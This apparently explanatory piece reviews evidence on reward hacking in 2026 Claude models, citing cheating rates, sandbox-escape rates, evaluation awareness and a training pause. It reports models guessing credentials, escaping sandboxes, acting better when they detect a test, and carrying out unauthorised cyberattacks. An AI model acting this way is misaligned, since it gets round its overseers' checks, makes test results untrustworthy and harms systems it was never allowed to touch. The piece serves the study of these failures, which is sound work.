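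Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model successfully cheats in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. It also reports that some environments in which the model operated a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing credentials, and that related hacking spread to environments outside the training set. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

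Better environments are only one possible reason for the low cheating rate. Anthropic has found that alignment training can also reduce reward hacking substantially, and a more capable model may cheat less because it can solve more of the tasks.

Later models have also improved on a related test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The test measures whether a model crosses the sandbox's boundary, not whether it fools a grader. The models also differ in many ways besides the quality of their training environments.

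Low rates of gaming in tests can also mean that a model recognises the tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

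In Anthropic's own audit, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice by Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it's hard to tell how much of the decline in cheating would carry over to ordinary use.

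Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had paused some work over safety concerns too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor these environments and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. By the end of August 2026, most training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review.

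Anthropic suspects that its quality control of training environments, including the April freeze, prevented more serious incidents, and that gaps in that quality control may have contributed to the incidents that occurred. The company doesn't report a parallel run without the repairs, so outsiders can't check either suspicion. The same problem applies to the February rollback of Mythos Preview.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which studies a model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments, is the closest production experiment to a controlled comparison. The trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which the checkpoint from before this training never did. This is direct evidence that training on hackable environments can cause serious misbehaviour.

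None of these production reports isolates the effect of hardening. Anthropic could isolate it by training a third model from the same checkpoint on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. The evaluation would have to include tasks with an obvious grader, because the model trained on the flawed environments appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour would not have earned a high reward.
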